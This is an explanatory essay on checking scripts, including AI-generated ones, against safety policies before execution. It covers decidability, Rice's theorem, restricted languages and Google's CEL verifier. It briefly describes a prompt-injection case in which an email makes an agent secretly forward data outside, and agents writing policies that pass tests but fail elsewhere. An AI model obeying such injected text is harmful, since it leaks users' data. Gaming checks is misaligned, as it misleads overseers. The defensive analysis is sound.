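# Verifying scripts against safety policies, and what loops and conditionals change

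## Scripts, policies and checking before execution

A script is a short program that calls tools or system functions with effects in the world, such as deleting files, sending mail or paying out money. A policy is a precise statement of what a script must never do in any run. Before running a script written by someone else or generated by an AI model, one can examine its text and try to show that no possible run breaks the policy. Static analysis means drawing conclusions about a program's runs without running it. It is usually called formal verification when the result is a mathematical proof that the program meets a stated property, within some model of how the program runs.

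How hard it is to check a script before running it depends heavily on the scripting language. A plain list of commands has one possible run. Conditionals multiply the possible runs, and a loop can give even a five-line script more of them than anyone could list.

### Who writes the scripts

Scripting was long done mainly by programmers and system administrators, but AI coding tools have opened it to more people. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), the company's coding agent had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026. About a fifth were knowledge workers, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers, and they increasingly used the agent to automate workflows and build small tools that once needed an engineer. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users grew more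 than fivefold in the first half of the year, with the fastest growth outside software development. Both sets of figures come from OpenAI and are about its own product, and neither includes a count of scripts. Still, it seems likely that many people now run code they could not have written and would struggle to read.

Models also write scripts for their own use. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts by calling tools, ordinarily requests one tool call, reads the result and then decides on the next. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, describes an alternative in which the model writes one program that makes all the calls. In its example, the model has to find which members of a 20-person team overspent their travel budget. With separate calls, it has to read more than 2,000 expense items. Instead, it can write a Python script that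 loops over the team, adds up each person's expenses, compares the sum with a limit and returns only the names and totals of the two or three people who overspent. On complex research tasks, this approach cut the average amount of text the model had to process by 37%. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* and OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* are similar, and both companies advertise loops and branches as reasons to use them. A checker that could handle only plain lists of commands would be of little use for such scripts.

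The travel script only reads data. For "writes or approval-sensitive actions", OpenAI advises developers to use separate tool calls by default, to keep a clear line between authorised and unauthorised actions. This is sensible, but it gives up the advantages of a script in the cases where a script could do harm. Proving that the script stays within policy would be one way to regain those advantages.

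Some evidence suggests that generated scripts need checking. In *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied scripts for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud servers, databases and firewall rules from a written description. They gave 458 requests from a public benchmark to five of OpenAI's smaller models and six open models, with versions dated from July 2024 to December 2025. Each model had up to five attempts per request, with a validator's error messages to help it. The researchers then ran Checkov, a static checker with built-in security policies, on the resulting scripts.

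Scripts typically had about five to fifteen violations each. Roughly three quarters of the violations fell into the two mildest grades and none was critical, though every model's output contained at least 159 high-severity violations. Most of GPT-5-mini's scripts got top marks for doing what the user had asked, but it also had the most violations of any model, 3,925, perhaps because models that set up more resources tended to break more policies. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a Terraform file describes a desired state while an agent's script carries out a sequence of actions, so the numbers can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of script. But other kinds of script can also be valid, do what the user wanted, and still break policy.

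There seems to be little research on the problem. Rashidi's July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers into 17 categories and put only one under static analysis of agent-generated code. That paper is a benchmark of how often coding agents write C and C++ code that is both correct and secure, and it offers no method of proof. The best combination of agent and model succeeded 23.8% of the time. The survey probably undercounts work in this area, because Rashidi searched for terms such as "sandbox" and "access control" but not "static analysis" or "verification".

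### A shop, four tools and three policies

Suppose an online shop lets its support staff, or an agent working for them, write scripts that use four tools. `fetch_orders` returns order records. `approve` records the shop's consent to a refund on a given order, `refund` pays out a given amount on it, and `send_email` sends a message to a given address. The shop has three policies:

1. The refunds in a run total at most $500.
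2. Order records never influence mail sent outside the company.
3. Approval precedes every refund: a script may refund an order only after approving that same order.

The mail policy guards against an attack described in *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025). A user asks an agent to summarise her inbox. One message contains an instruction to forward the summary to an outside address and not to mention it. The agent follows the instruction because it cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Meijer's first remedy is to have the model write the whole script before it reads any mail, so that nothing in the mail can add a step. But a malicious tool description or user can still induce the model to write the leak into the script. Meijer therefore adds a check between writing the script and running it, and calls the result "generate, verify, then execute". Java and .NET similarly verify compiled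 code before running it, though for more basic properties such as memory safety.

### Why check before the run

The shop could also test the script on sample orders. *Static Program Analysis*, by Møller and Schwartzbach, notes that testing can reveal errors but cannot show their absence. For example, a script that overpays only when eleven orders arrive on the same day will pass every test that has ten orders a day. By contrast, a static analysis can cover every possible execution if it makes the right kind of approximation.

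The shop could run the script in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* lists sandboxing as a basic requirement for running generated code, along with resource limits and monitoring. But a refund script needs the `refund` tool, and once the shop makes that tool available, a sandbox would not block the thirteenth $40 refund, which brings the total to $520. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off: a fixed menu of tools is easy to control but limits what an agent can do, while a sandboxed interpreter lets the agent write any program but controls only coarse matters such as file and network access.

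The shop could instead monitor the script as it runs. Meijer objects that by the time a monitor detects a malicious action, some of the damage may already have happened. This objection is slightly too strong, because the monitors that Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* analysed in 2000 halt a program when it is about to break the policy, so the offending step never takes place. But these monitors can't undo earlier steps. If a monitor halts a script at the thirteenth refund, the script has already made twelve, and somebody has to work out which customers have their money and decide what to do about it. Checking the script before it starts avoids this problem, because a rejected script makes no refunds.

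A monitor can use only the steps the current run has taken so far, while an analysis of the program's text can cover every possible run.

### The vocabulary of proof

Seven terms recur in work on checking scripts.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | One sequence of actions that a script can carry out, given particular inputs and tool results | Approve order 17, refund $200 on it, stop |
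| Policy | A precise statement of what no run may do | No run may refund more than $500 in total |
| Precondition | What must hold before an action or script begins | `refund` requires an amount of zero or more |
| Postcondition | What holds afterwards, provided the precondition held | After `refund(order, 200)`, the total paid out is exactly $200 higher |
| Counterexample | A concrete input or run that breaks the policy | The input 501, for a script that refunds whatever amount a customer types in |
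| Sound | Said of a checker that never accepts a script which can break the policy | A checker that rejects every script containing the word `refund` is sound for the $500 limit |
| False alarm | The rejection of a script that in fact obeys the policy | The same checker rejects a script whose only refund is for $20 |

Schneider gives "policy" an exact form. Write *R*(*S*) for the set of all runs of a script *S*. A policy *P* is a yes-or-no condition on such sets, and *S* obeys the policy when *P*(*R*(*S*)) is true. For the $500 limit, the condition breaks up run by run:

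*P*(*R*(*S*)) is true exactly when total(*r*) ≤ 500 for every run *r* in *R*(*S*).

One bad run is therefore enough to show that a script breaks that kind of policy. The mail policy can't be checked one run at a time. Suppose a script sends the words "all done" to an outside address. If it sends them whatever the order records contain, the message reveals nothing about the orders. If it sends them only when a certain customer's order arrived damaged, the message reveals something about that order. Nobody can tell which from that run alone, because the answer depends on what the script would have done with different records.

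A postcondition can also be too weak to rule out unwanted changes. Meijer imagines a user who asks a model to delete two files, `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the model writes a script that deletes every text file (`*.txt`). If the postcondition requires only that `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` no longer exist, the script satisfies it. Adding a frame condition, a clause requiring that everything else stays unchanged, makes the script fail the check.

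### Why a sound checker turns away good scripts

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, as the crude checker in the table shows. Meyer's *Soundness and Completeness* gives the example of a bank that prevents all card fraud by refusing every transaction. Ideally, a checker would also be complete, meaning that it accepts every script that obeys the policy. For most properties of interest in an ordinary programming language, Rice's theorem implies that no checker can be both, so a sound checker has to approximate by rejecting some scripts that obey the policy.

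Here is how a much more reasonable checker comes to reject a harmless script:

```
if order.damaged:
    refund(order, 300)
if not order.damaged:
    refund(order, 250)
```

An order is either damaged or not, so no run pays more than $300. A checker that treats each `if` separately and assumes that its body might run would add $300 and $250, get $550 and reject the script. This assumption keeps the checker sound because it can only overstate what the script pays, but it also causes the false alarm. A checker that tracked the link between the two tests would accept the script, but it would have to do more work and would still overestimate what some other scripts pay.

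Meyer thinks that, if a checker must make one kind of error, missing a violation is worse than raising a false alarm. But he adds that in practice "false alarms kill an analyzer", because people stop reading the warnings. A useful measure is precision, the share of a checker's rejections that are correct. If a checker rejects ten scripts and eight of them can break the policy, its precision is 0.8. In the shop's case, the other two rejections leave customers waiting for money that the policy allowed the script to pay.

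### Four versions of the refund script

Version A has neither branches nor loops.

```
approve("order-17")
refund("order-17", 200)
approve("order-42")
refund("order-42", 150)
```

The script obeys the $500 limit, and the proof is short. The total is $0 before the first refund. By the postcondition of `refund`, it is $200 after the first refund and 200 + 150 = $350 after the second. The script has no other path, and a run cut short by a tool failure pays less, so every run pays at most $350. The proof relies on the postcondition. If `refund` also paid back a delivery charge that the postcondition omitted, the arithmetic would still be correct, but the conclusion might be false. This is why the proof holds only "within a model of how the program runs".

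Version B handles two orders, and what it pays on each depends on the order's condition.

```
first, second = fetch_orders(2)

approve(first)
if first.damaged:
    refund(first, 300)
else:
    refund(first, 100)

approve(second)
if second.damaged:
    refund(second, 300)
else:
    refund(second, 100)
```

The total can no longer be determined from the script's text, because the script looks up which orders arrived damaged only when it runs. The check therefore has to determine whether any combination of damaged orders could take the total past $500.

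Version C has a loop with a ceiling on the number of rounds.

```
orders = fetch_orders(10)      # returns at most ten orders
for order in orders:
    approve(order)
    refund(order, 40)
```

The same two lines may run ten times, three times, or not at all. Does the limit hold in every case, and can a checker show this without trying each one?

Version D has no upper limit. It processes however many complaints arrive, each with an amount of zero or more, and keeps its own running total of what it has paid.

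```
total = 0
for complaint in complaints:   # any number of them
    if total + complaint.amount <= 500:
        approve(complaint.order)
        refund(complaint.order, complaint.amount)
        total = total + complaint.amount
```

The loop has no maximum number of rounds, so a checker cannot go through every possible run. Does the test inside the loop still keep the refunds within $500, and how could we prove it?

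## What branches and loops do to decidability

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every case. "Can any run of this script refund more than $500?" is decidable for scripts with a single path, like version A, because a checker can add up the amounts and compare the sum with 500. Conditionals increase the computation needed to answer the question. Loops and some kinds of arithmetic can make it undecidable.

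### Branches multiply the paths

A path is one route through a script's branches. Version B has two conditionals, and the state of one order doesn't affect the other, so the script has 2 × 2 = 4 paths. A row of *n* independent conditionals gives 2ⁿ paths, which is 1,024 for ten conditionals and 1,048,576 for twenty. A checker that took a millisecond per path would need about 17 minutes for twenty conditionals and about 35 years for forty.

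These figures are upper limits. A chain of twenty `elif` tests has only 21 paths, because a run takes one branch of the chain. Tests can also depend on each other, which makes some paths impossible. The script that refunded $300 on a damaged order and $250 on an undamaged one had two conditionals, but only two of its four paths could occur.

A checker can often avoid checking every path separately, but probably not always. In *Analysis of Boolean Programs* (2013), Godefroid and Yannakakis worked out how hard it is to tell whether any run of a program can reach a given line when all its variables are either true or false. For programs without loops or procedure calls, the problem is NP-complete. A method that solved every case quickly would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as timetabling, for which none is known.

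All this affects how much computation checking takes. A checker can finish a finite list of paths if it can decide, for each one, whether any input sends the script down that path and breaks the policy. It can do this for simple arithmetic. Ibarra and Leininger (1980), in *The Complexity of the Equivalence Problem for Straight-Line Programs*, showed that an algorithm can decide whether two loop-free programs always give the same output if the programs only add, subtract, compare, and multiply or divide by constants. The refund question is a special case, because we can have the script output 1 if its total exceeds 500 and 0 otherwise, then check whether it always gives the same output as a program that always outputs 0.

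### Loops and the halting problem

Version C handles at most ten orders, so its loop runs between zero and ten times and the script has 11 paths. If the loop body also contained a test for damage, there would be 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 paths. Version D has no such limit, so no finite list can include all its paths, because one more complaint than the longest listed path handles would produce a new one.

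A checker may still prove something about version D, because a single argument can sometimes cover every round of a loop. But it can no longer fall back on a slow method that is certain to finish. Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem shows that no method, however clever, works for all programs.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Suppose someone had written a function `halts(p, x)` that always returned the right answer. Then one could write this:

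```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass              # run forever
```

When `contrary` is given its own text, it runs forever if `halts` returns true and stops if `halts` returns false. Both answers are wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

A perfect checker for refund scripts would bring it back. Take any program `p` and input `x`, and write a script of two lines:

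```
run(p, x)                     # a computation that calls no tools
refund("order-17", 501)
```

The script exceeds the $500 limit exactly when `p` stops on `x`, so a checker that always answered correctly would solve the halting problem. Replacing the refund with a call to any forbidden tool extends the argument to the policy "this script never calls that tool". In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies this construction to a gatekeeper that must decide, from the code alone, whether to run programs written by an AI assistant.

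Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, generalises the result to any property that depends only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide such a property for every program in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of such a property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether a script contains the word `refund`, which a simple search can settle.

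Rice's original theorem concerns the results that programs return, so it fits scripts poorly, since a script can pay out money without returning anything. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, restate the theorem for the actions a program performs. Their proof has the same structure as the two-line script. They take a program *q* that breaks the policy and build a new program that silently simulates `p` on `x` and then behaves like *q*. The new program breaks the policy if `p` stops, and does nothing visible if `p` never stops. All three of the shop's policies allow a script to do nothing, and each forbids something, so all three are undecidable for scripts in an unrestricted language.

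### What exactly is impossible

The theorems rule out a single checker that always gives an answer, is always right, and works for every script in the language, but they allow a proof about a particular script, or a sound checker that rejects whatever it cannot prove.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that rejects every bad program and accepts every good one. Most checkers guarantee only that they reject every bad program. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it claims that a framework that gives an agent an unrestricted programming language and then analyses its programs is "attempting to do what Rice proved impossible in 1953".

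Violations of the $500 limit are easier to confirm than compliance. Running a script on a suitable input will eventually show that it pays too much, but a script that has stayed within the limit for a million steps may exceed it on the next one. The mail policy is harder to check, since Pérez-Acle proves that for confidentiality neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed. Checking for a leak means comparing two runs. If one has sent "all done" and the other has sent nothing, that difference doesn't prove a leak, because the second run may still send the same words.

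Pérez-Acle also gives an example of a script whose safety depends on an open problem in mathematics. Adapted to the shop, it looks like this:

```
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
refund("order-17", 501)
```

The script makes its refund only if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and it was still unresolved in November 2026. Proving that this four-line script obeys the policy would mean proving the conjecture. Testing helps little. In Pérez-Acle's simulation, a million steps took the script past every even number up to 2,000,004 without triggering the refund, and the conjecture has no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

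For every sound checker, there is also a compliant script it can't certify. Given the checker's code, one can write a script that searches for evidence the checker would accept as proof of the script's own compliance, and that violates the policy by refunding $501 if it finds any. A sound checker can't accept any such evidence, because the script would then find it and make the refund. The script therefore never makes the refund and is compliant. It is only slightly longer than the checker's code. One could add this script to the checker as a special case, but there would then be another compliant script that the enlarged checker can't certify.

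Such scripts may be rare unless someone writes them to get past the checker. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine and found that about 1.6% of them performed the forbidden operation. Half of the violations came within about six steps, and a 128-step test caught all of them, excluding programs whose behaviour the simulation could not determine. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This is plausible, although, as Pérez-Acle recognises, random instructions are not much like the scripts that people or models write. Nobody handling refunds would write the Goldbach script by accident, but an attacker might write it deliberately, and the shop has to allow for that if malicious text can influence the model that writes the script.

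### Scripts that always end

In all these examples, the script contains a computation that may never finish. An obvious remedy is a language in which every script ends. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose a similar halting constraint for AI models, which guarantees that a model reaches a final state in finitely many steps. Guaranteed termination removes the halting problem, but it doesn't make every policy decidable.

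The standard example of a language whose programs always end is LOOP, which Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie described in *The complexity of loop programs* in 1967. It works on registers that hold whole numbers of any size, zero or greater, and has five instructions:

- `X = Y` copies one register into another.
- `X = X + 1` adds one.
- `X = 0` clears a register.
- `LOOP X` begins a block that the program repeats as many times as the number in `X`.
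- `END` closes the block.

The program reads the number of repetitions once, on entering the loop. Changing `X` inside the block has no effect on it. So the following program doubles `X` and then stops, although it looks as if it might chase its own tail:

```
LOOP X
    X = X + 1
END
```

Every LOOP program stops, whatever values its registers start with. LOOP programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, which include multiplication, exponentiation, the *x*th prime, and nearly every other function on whole numbers that people use in practice.

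Meyer and Ritchie showed that the depth of a program's nested loops gives an upper bound on its running time. For one level of loops, the bound comes from repeatedly doubling the largest input, for two levels from repeated exponentials, and for three from towers of powers 2^2^…^2 whose height depends on the input. They remark that if nothing smaller than the seventh function in this series bounds a program's running time, the program might as well contain an infinite loop, because on inputs larger than two it would run for longer than the Milky Way will exist. They also proved that it is undecidable whether a program with three or more levels of nesting runs faster than its loops suggest, even though all of these programs stop.

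The refund question is also undecidable for scripts that always end. The proof uses a problem David Hilbert posed in 1900, which asks for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich showed that no such method exists, and Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970. According to *Diophantine Equations over ℤ* (2025), eleven unknowns are enough to make the problem undecidable. In *A Formal Proof of Complexity Bounds on Diophantine Equations*, Bayer and David (2025) use the proof assistant Isabelle to verify a construction that yields bounds of this kind.

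Now write *p* for some polynomial in eleven unknowns, and consider a script that takes eleven whole numbers from a form:

```
x1, x2, ..., x11 = read_form()
if p(x1, x2, ..., x11) == 0:
    refund("order-17", 501)
```

This script has no loop and one conditional, so it has two paths and always ends. One path issues a refund that breaks the $500 limit, and some input leads to that path exactly when the equation *p* = 0 has a solution in whole numbers. A checker that was right about every script of this form could decide which of these equations have solutions, and no algorithm can do that. With unbounded integers and built-in multiplication, a single conditional is therefore enough to make the policy undecidable.

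LOOP has no multiplication instruction, but a program can multiply two numbers by putting one loop inside another. LOOP's registers can't hold negative numbers, so the program has to represent each unknown as the difference between two registers and move the negative terms to the other side of the equation. With an added `refund` instruction, a LOOP program can do everything the eleven-number script does.

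The question is decidable if the equation has only one unknown. In *x*³ − 7*x* − 6 = 0, for instance, any whole-number solution must divide 6, so a checker only has to try ±1, ±2, ±3 and ±6. It would find that 3 is a solution and report it as a counterexample.

The choice of arithmetic matters just as much. Ibarra and Leininger studied programs with no conditionals and only three operations: setting a variable to 1, adding two variables, and dividing one variable by another and dropping the remainder. They showed that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program of this kind outputs 0 for all inputs, even if the programs are limited to those that only ever output 0 or 1. A script that computes such an output *x* and ends with `refund("order-17", 501 * x)` has one path, like version A, but no checker can be right about all such scripts.

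Some loops, however, preserve decidability. Ibarra and Rosier (1984), in *The equivalence problem and correctness formulas for a simple class of programs*, studied programs that can set, copy, increase and decrease variables and repeat a block a given number of times, but cannot nest loops. These programs compute only functions that can be described in Presburger arithmetic, a decidable arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication of one variable by another. The payments in version C, at most ten orders at $40 each, fit this pattern. The programs stay decidable if one adds the instruction "if *x* = 0, set *x* to a constant". If the added instruction is instead "if *x* = 0, set *x* to *y* + 1", many questions become undecidable, including whether two programs always give the same output.

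Amer and colleagues mention that if programs are restricted to those that halt within a number of steps that can be computed from their text, a checker can find out whether a program is harmful by running it. In their model a program reads its input one symbol at a time, so a limit on steps also limits how much input it can read, which leaves finitely many inputs to try. This doesn't contradict the polynomial script, because a LOOP program may take more steps for larger inputs, and there are infinitely many of those.

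### Fixed-size numbers and bounded memory

Real computers don't have unbounded integers. If each number in the polynomial script has 64 bits, there are 2⁷⁰⁴ possible inputs, a number with 212 digits. The question is then decidable, because a checker could in principle try them all.

Checking a script with unbounded loops against a policy also becomes decidable when the script's memory is limited. Suppose a script has *m* bits of memory, including the record of which line it has reached, and takes no new input once it has started. It can be in at most 2ᵐ different states. If it has not broken the policy after 2ᵐ steps, it must have been in the same state twice, and from then on it can only repeat itself. But if *m* is just 64, a computer running a billion steps a second would need about 585 years to complete 2⁶⁴ steps.

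Better algorithms help in many cases, though the worst cases remain hard. When a program has loops, deciding whether it can reach a given line is PSPACE-complete instead of NP-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. If a loop-free script can violate a policy, a short run shows the violation, and anyone can replay it. A script with a loop may count through an enormous range of values before it does any harm, so replaying that run could take too long to be practical. If procedures can also call themselves, the analysis provably needs exponential time in the worst case. Godefroid and Yannakakis point out that their results for programs with true-or-false variables also cover 64-bit numbers, because such variables can encode any variable with finitely many values.

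A time limit on scripts raises the same difficulty. If a script may run for at most *T* steps, running it for *T* steps will show whether it misbehaves on a given input. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and always be much faster than this. The proof uses a script that runs the checker on the script's own text and, if the checker answers before time is up, does the opposite of what it predicted. In a simulation, eight checkers were each tested on a script written to defeat them, and only the one that ran its script for the full time was right.

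Pérez-Acle concludes that, in the worst case, a pre-run check that is never wrong can't do better than running the script in a sandbox. This comparison is for a single fixed input. But the shop doesn't know in advance which orders `fetch_orders` will return, and a trial run with today's orders would not cover tomorrow's.

### Obeying a policy and coming to an end

The shop's policies restrict what may happen. None of them requires a script to finish, and a script that does nothing forever obeys all three. The two requirements can come apart completely:

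```
approve("order-17")
refund("order-17", 20)
while k > 1:
    k = 3 * k + 1 if is_odd(k) else k // 2
```

This script pays $20 whatever the value of `k`, so it is easy to prove that it stays within the limit. The claim that it ends for every starting value of `k` is the Collatz conjecture, another problem still open in November 2026. A LOOP program, by contrast, always ends but may pay out far more than the limit allows.

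The two kinds of requirement also need different proofs. Proving that a loop ends usually means finding a quantity that shrinks with every round and cannot shrink forever. Proving that the loop never overpays requires a fact about the total that stays true from round to round. A single bad run is enough to show that a program breaks a limit on refunds, but Pérez-Acle shows that watching a program cannot settle in general whether it answers every request. The program may answer one request and not the next, and a missing answer may only be late.

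The shop may well want its scripts to end, because a customer waiting for a refund gets nothing from a stuck one. It can replace the requirement "ends eventually" with "ends within a minute" and enforce that with a timer. The timer will stop the script, but the job may be left half done.

### Ways out

In Pérez-Acle's terms, the shop needs a set of scripts that a machine can recognise and that contains everything the shop must accept and nothing that breaks the policy. If the shop is content to accept ordinary refund scripts, it can have such a set even though no machine can classify every script correctly.

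One way to get decidability is to restrict the language. Many policies become decidable if the language has no unbounded loops and cannot multiply one variable by another, and a script's job may not need either feature. A milder restriction is to cap computation. The Ethereum blockchain limits how long any program can run by giving every transaction a budget, called gas.

Another way is to keep a richer language and accept some false alarms from an approximate check. The Linux kernel does this with the small programs, written in a language called eBPF, that users can load into it. The number of false alarms depends on how crude the approximation is. The crudest possible rule accepts only programs that don't contain the forbidden operation at all, so in the shop it would reject every refund script. Pérez-Acle tested this rule on every possible machine with three, four and five states. It never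 accepted a bad machine, but the share of good machines it accepted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five.

The shop can also require a proof along with the script. Checking a proof is routine and always finishes, but finding one may take ingenuity or luck, so this approach gives up full automation, at least in the search. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes the goal of program analysis as settling every property of every program, fully automatically and in finite time. It lists assisted proving among the techniques people developed because no tool can do all of that.

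Finally, the shop can leave part of the check to run time. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on certain actions exactly, stopping every forbidden action and no permitted one, as long as it can observe and block every action. The monitor can enforce the $500 limit just as simply by keeping a running total, without predicting whether the script would ever exceed it. It can't enforce the mail policy exactly, though, because that policy is not about single runs.

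Version D combines a check at run time with a check beforehand. The script itself tests `total + complaint.amount <= 500`, so the checker has to prove only that every refund comes after the test and that `total` always equals the amount paid so far. It doesn't have to predict how many complaints will arrive or how large they will be.

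## Languages restricted so that they can be analysed

A language designer can avoid many hard cases by leaving out the features that cause them. In a language without `while` or recursion (functions that call themselves), every script ends. If a language has no assignment, a checker doesn't have to track how variables change from line to line. These restrictions limit what people can write, but they let a checker answer more questions about each script.

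| Language | What people write in it | Iteration | What the design buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEL (Google) | Conditions and small calculations inside a larger program | Built-in operations on finite lists | Every expression ends and changes nothing in the world |
| Cedar (Amazon) | Rules about who may do what | None | A solver can reason about every possible request |
| Starlark (Google) | Instructions for building software | `for` over finite lists, but no `while` or recursion | Every script ends |
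| Bitcoin Script | Conditions for spending a coin | None | The length of a script limits the number of steps |
| Ethereum bytecode | Programs that hold and move money | Unrestricted | Nothing by itself, but a fee for each step makes every run end |

### The Common Expression Language

A program in CEL, the Common Expression Language, is a single expression. A larger program, the host, supplies its inputs and acts on the result. Google's *Common Expressions For Portable Policy and Beyond* (2024) gives an example from Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines at once:

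```
object.spec.replicas <= 5
```

With this rule in place, Kubernetes rejects any configuration that asks for more than five copies of a program.

CEL has arithmetic, comparisons and a conditional, but no assignment and no loop statement. For lists, it has a few built-in operations called macros. `orders.all(o, o.amount <= 40)` is true if every order passes the test. `exists` is true if at least one does, `filter` returns the ones that pass, and `map` computes a value from each element. The list is complete before the macro starts and cannot grow, so the macro always ends. CEL is therefore not Turing-complete, which Google's *Common Expression Language* calls "a feature of the language design".

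CEL functions can't have visible side effects either, so version C of the refund script, which pays out money as it goes along, has no direct equivalent. A CEL expression can instead return a list of proposed refunds for the host to pay:

```
orders.map(o, {"order": o.id, "amount": 40})
```

If the evaluation fails halfway, nobody has received any money. The host can also check the finished list against the $500 limit before it pays anything. Standard CEL can't add up the amounts itself, because none of its macros carries a running total from one element to the next.

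### Cedar, Starlark and two blockchains

Cedar is narrower still. A Cedar policy settles whether a given user may perform a given action on a given object:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.paid_so_far + context.amount <= 500 };
```

This rule is the test from version D, moved out of the script. Cedar policies have no loops, so a solver can check them for all requests at once, and Google says Cedar checks that policies are correct when people write them. But such a proof covers each request separately. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so the host must supply `paid_so_far` each time. If the host doesn't update it, the rule will allow any number of $500 refunds.

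Starlark looks like Python, and versions C and D would run in it almost unchanged if the host supplied the shop's four tools. The body of a `for` loop can't add to the list it is looping over, so the number of rounds is fixed when the loop starts, as in LOOP programs. A Starlark script therefore always ends. But Starlark can multiply integers of any size, so it is easy to write the script that pays $501 if a polynomial in eleven unknowns equals zero. No checker can therefore decide the $500 limit for every Starlark script.

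Bitcoin Script has conditionals but no way to jump backwards, so each instruction runs at most once. Even so, some scripts could use a lot of memory. An early version of the language had an instruction that joined two pieces of data end to end. Joining a piece of data to a copy of itself doubles its size, and without a cap, forty repetitions would turn one byte into about a terabyte. Bitcoin's developers disabled the instruction in 2010. Others have since proposed bringing it back with a 520-byte limit on the result.

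Ethereum allows loops and charges for each step in gas. If a program uses up its budget, the network undoes everything the program did but keeps the fee. The shop could charge for steps too, but it couldn't undo refunds and emails that a run had sent before it was cut short. Charging for steps also guarantees only that a run ends. A program can still break the policy in its first few steps, and a harmless program can fail because it runs out of gas. In 2016, a gambling program called GovernMental was temporarily unable to pay its winner about 1,100 ether because clearing its list of players needed more gas than one transaction was allowed.

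### Google's verifier for CEL

In 2024, Google recommended a lighter alternative to formal verification, which it said often scales badly to large amounts of data. It also pointed out that regulations in ordinary language are often ambiguous, so any logical translation of them is too. The alternative was to use CEL to evaluate a rule with some inputs missing and return true, false, error or unknown. For example, `false && approved` is false whatever the value of `approved`, so the host can act on the result immediately.

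This method evaluates each part of an expression separately. If `damaged` is missing, `damaged || !damaged` comes out as unknown, although it is true whether or not the order is damaged. The crude checker that added a $300 refund for damaged orders to a $250 refund for undamaged ones had the same weakness.

By August 2026, Google had also built a verifier. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) explains that AI agents now write and rewrite policies, and that an agent may write a policy that fits the existing tests but fails on other inputs. The verifier translates CEL into formulas for Z3, an SMT solver, which looks for values that make a formula true. The translation is simpler than for most languages because CEL expressions have no assignments or side effects.

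A user can ask for three things. An equivalence query asks whether two expressions always give the same result, which is useful after an agent has tidied up a rule. In Google's example, the original rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production only:

```
(is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
```

The rewritten version is shorter:

```
is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

CEL applies `&&` before `||`, so the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. The verifier reports a violation, with `is_prod = false` and port 443 as the counterexample.

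A validity query checks whether an expression is true for every input. For example, if an engineer assumes that every request uses either a port up to 80 or one above 1024, the verifier finds port 81 as a counterexample.

An invariant query has assumptions and an assertion, and asks whether the assertion holds whenever the assumptions do. Google's example is a policy that decides whether to admit a piece of software to a cluster of machines. The policy applies the first of these rules that matches:

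1. If the software is privileged and meant for production, admit it.
2. If the requester is an administrator or the request has approval, admit it.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

Under the invariant, the policy must refuse the software if the requester is not an administrator and the request has no approval. The verifier looks for an input that meets both conditions but is still admitted. Rule 2 cannot admit such an input, but rule 1 does when the software is privileged and meant for production. The counterexample therefore sets privileged and production to true and approval to false. It also gives the requester an empty list of groups, because the policy defines an administrator as someone whose groups include "admin". Deleting rule 1 would repair the policy.

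Hosts can add their own functions to CEL, and the verifier may have no formula for them. If a refund rule calls `cleared_by_fraud_team(order)`, for example, Z3 could assume that the function returns any value and report a violation that could never happen. To prevent this, the verifier tracks which results depend on such functions and reports "Inconclusive" when a possible violation rests on one. Google says that every violation the verifier reports is therefore real and reproducible.

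Google presents "Inconclusive" as a way to avoid holding up a team's automatic pre-release checks with a false alarm, but avoiding false alarms doesn't make the verifier sound. If those checks let inconclusive policies through, some of those policies may be unsafe. A sound procedure would have to reject them or send them to a person.

The verifier also has a configurable limit on depth. According to Google, this stops the solver from looping forever on quantifiers, which are statements of the form "for every element", and limits the computation needed to compare nested lists. The announcement does not explain how the verifier encodes macros such as `all`, or whether "Verified" covers inputs beyond the limit. The verifier could turn a macro into a quantified statement, which covers lists of every length but may leave the solver without an answer. It could also turn the macro into a separate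 test for each of the first *k* elements, which is easier for the solver, but then the result holds only for lists of up to *k* elements.

Google calls its method bounded model checking, which usually means a search up to a fixed bound. If a rule refunds $40 on every order in a list, only lists of thirteen or more orders break the $500 limit, so a check that stopped at ten orders would miss the violation. If "Verified" means only that the search found no counterexample within its bound, Google's promise of "mathematical certainty across the infinite spectrum of inputs" is too strong.

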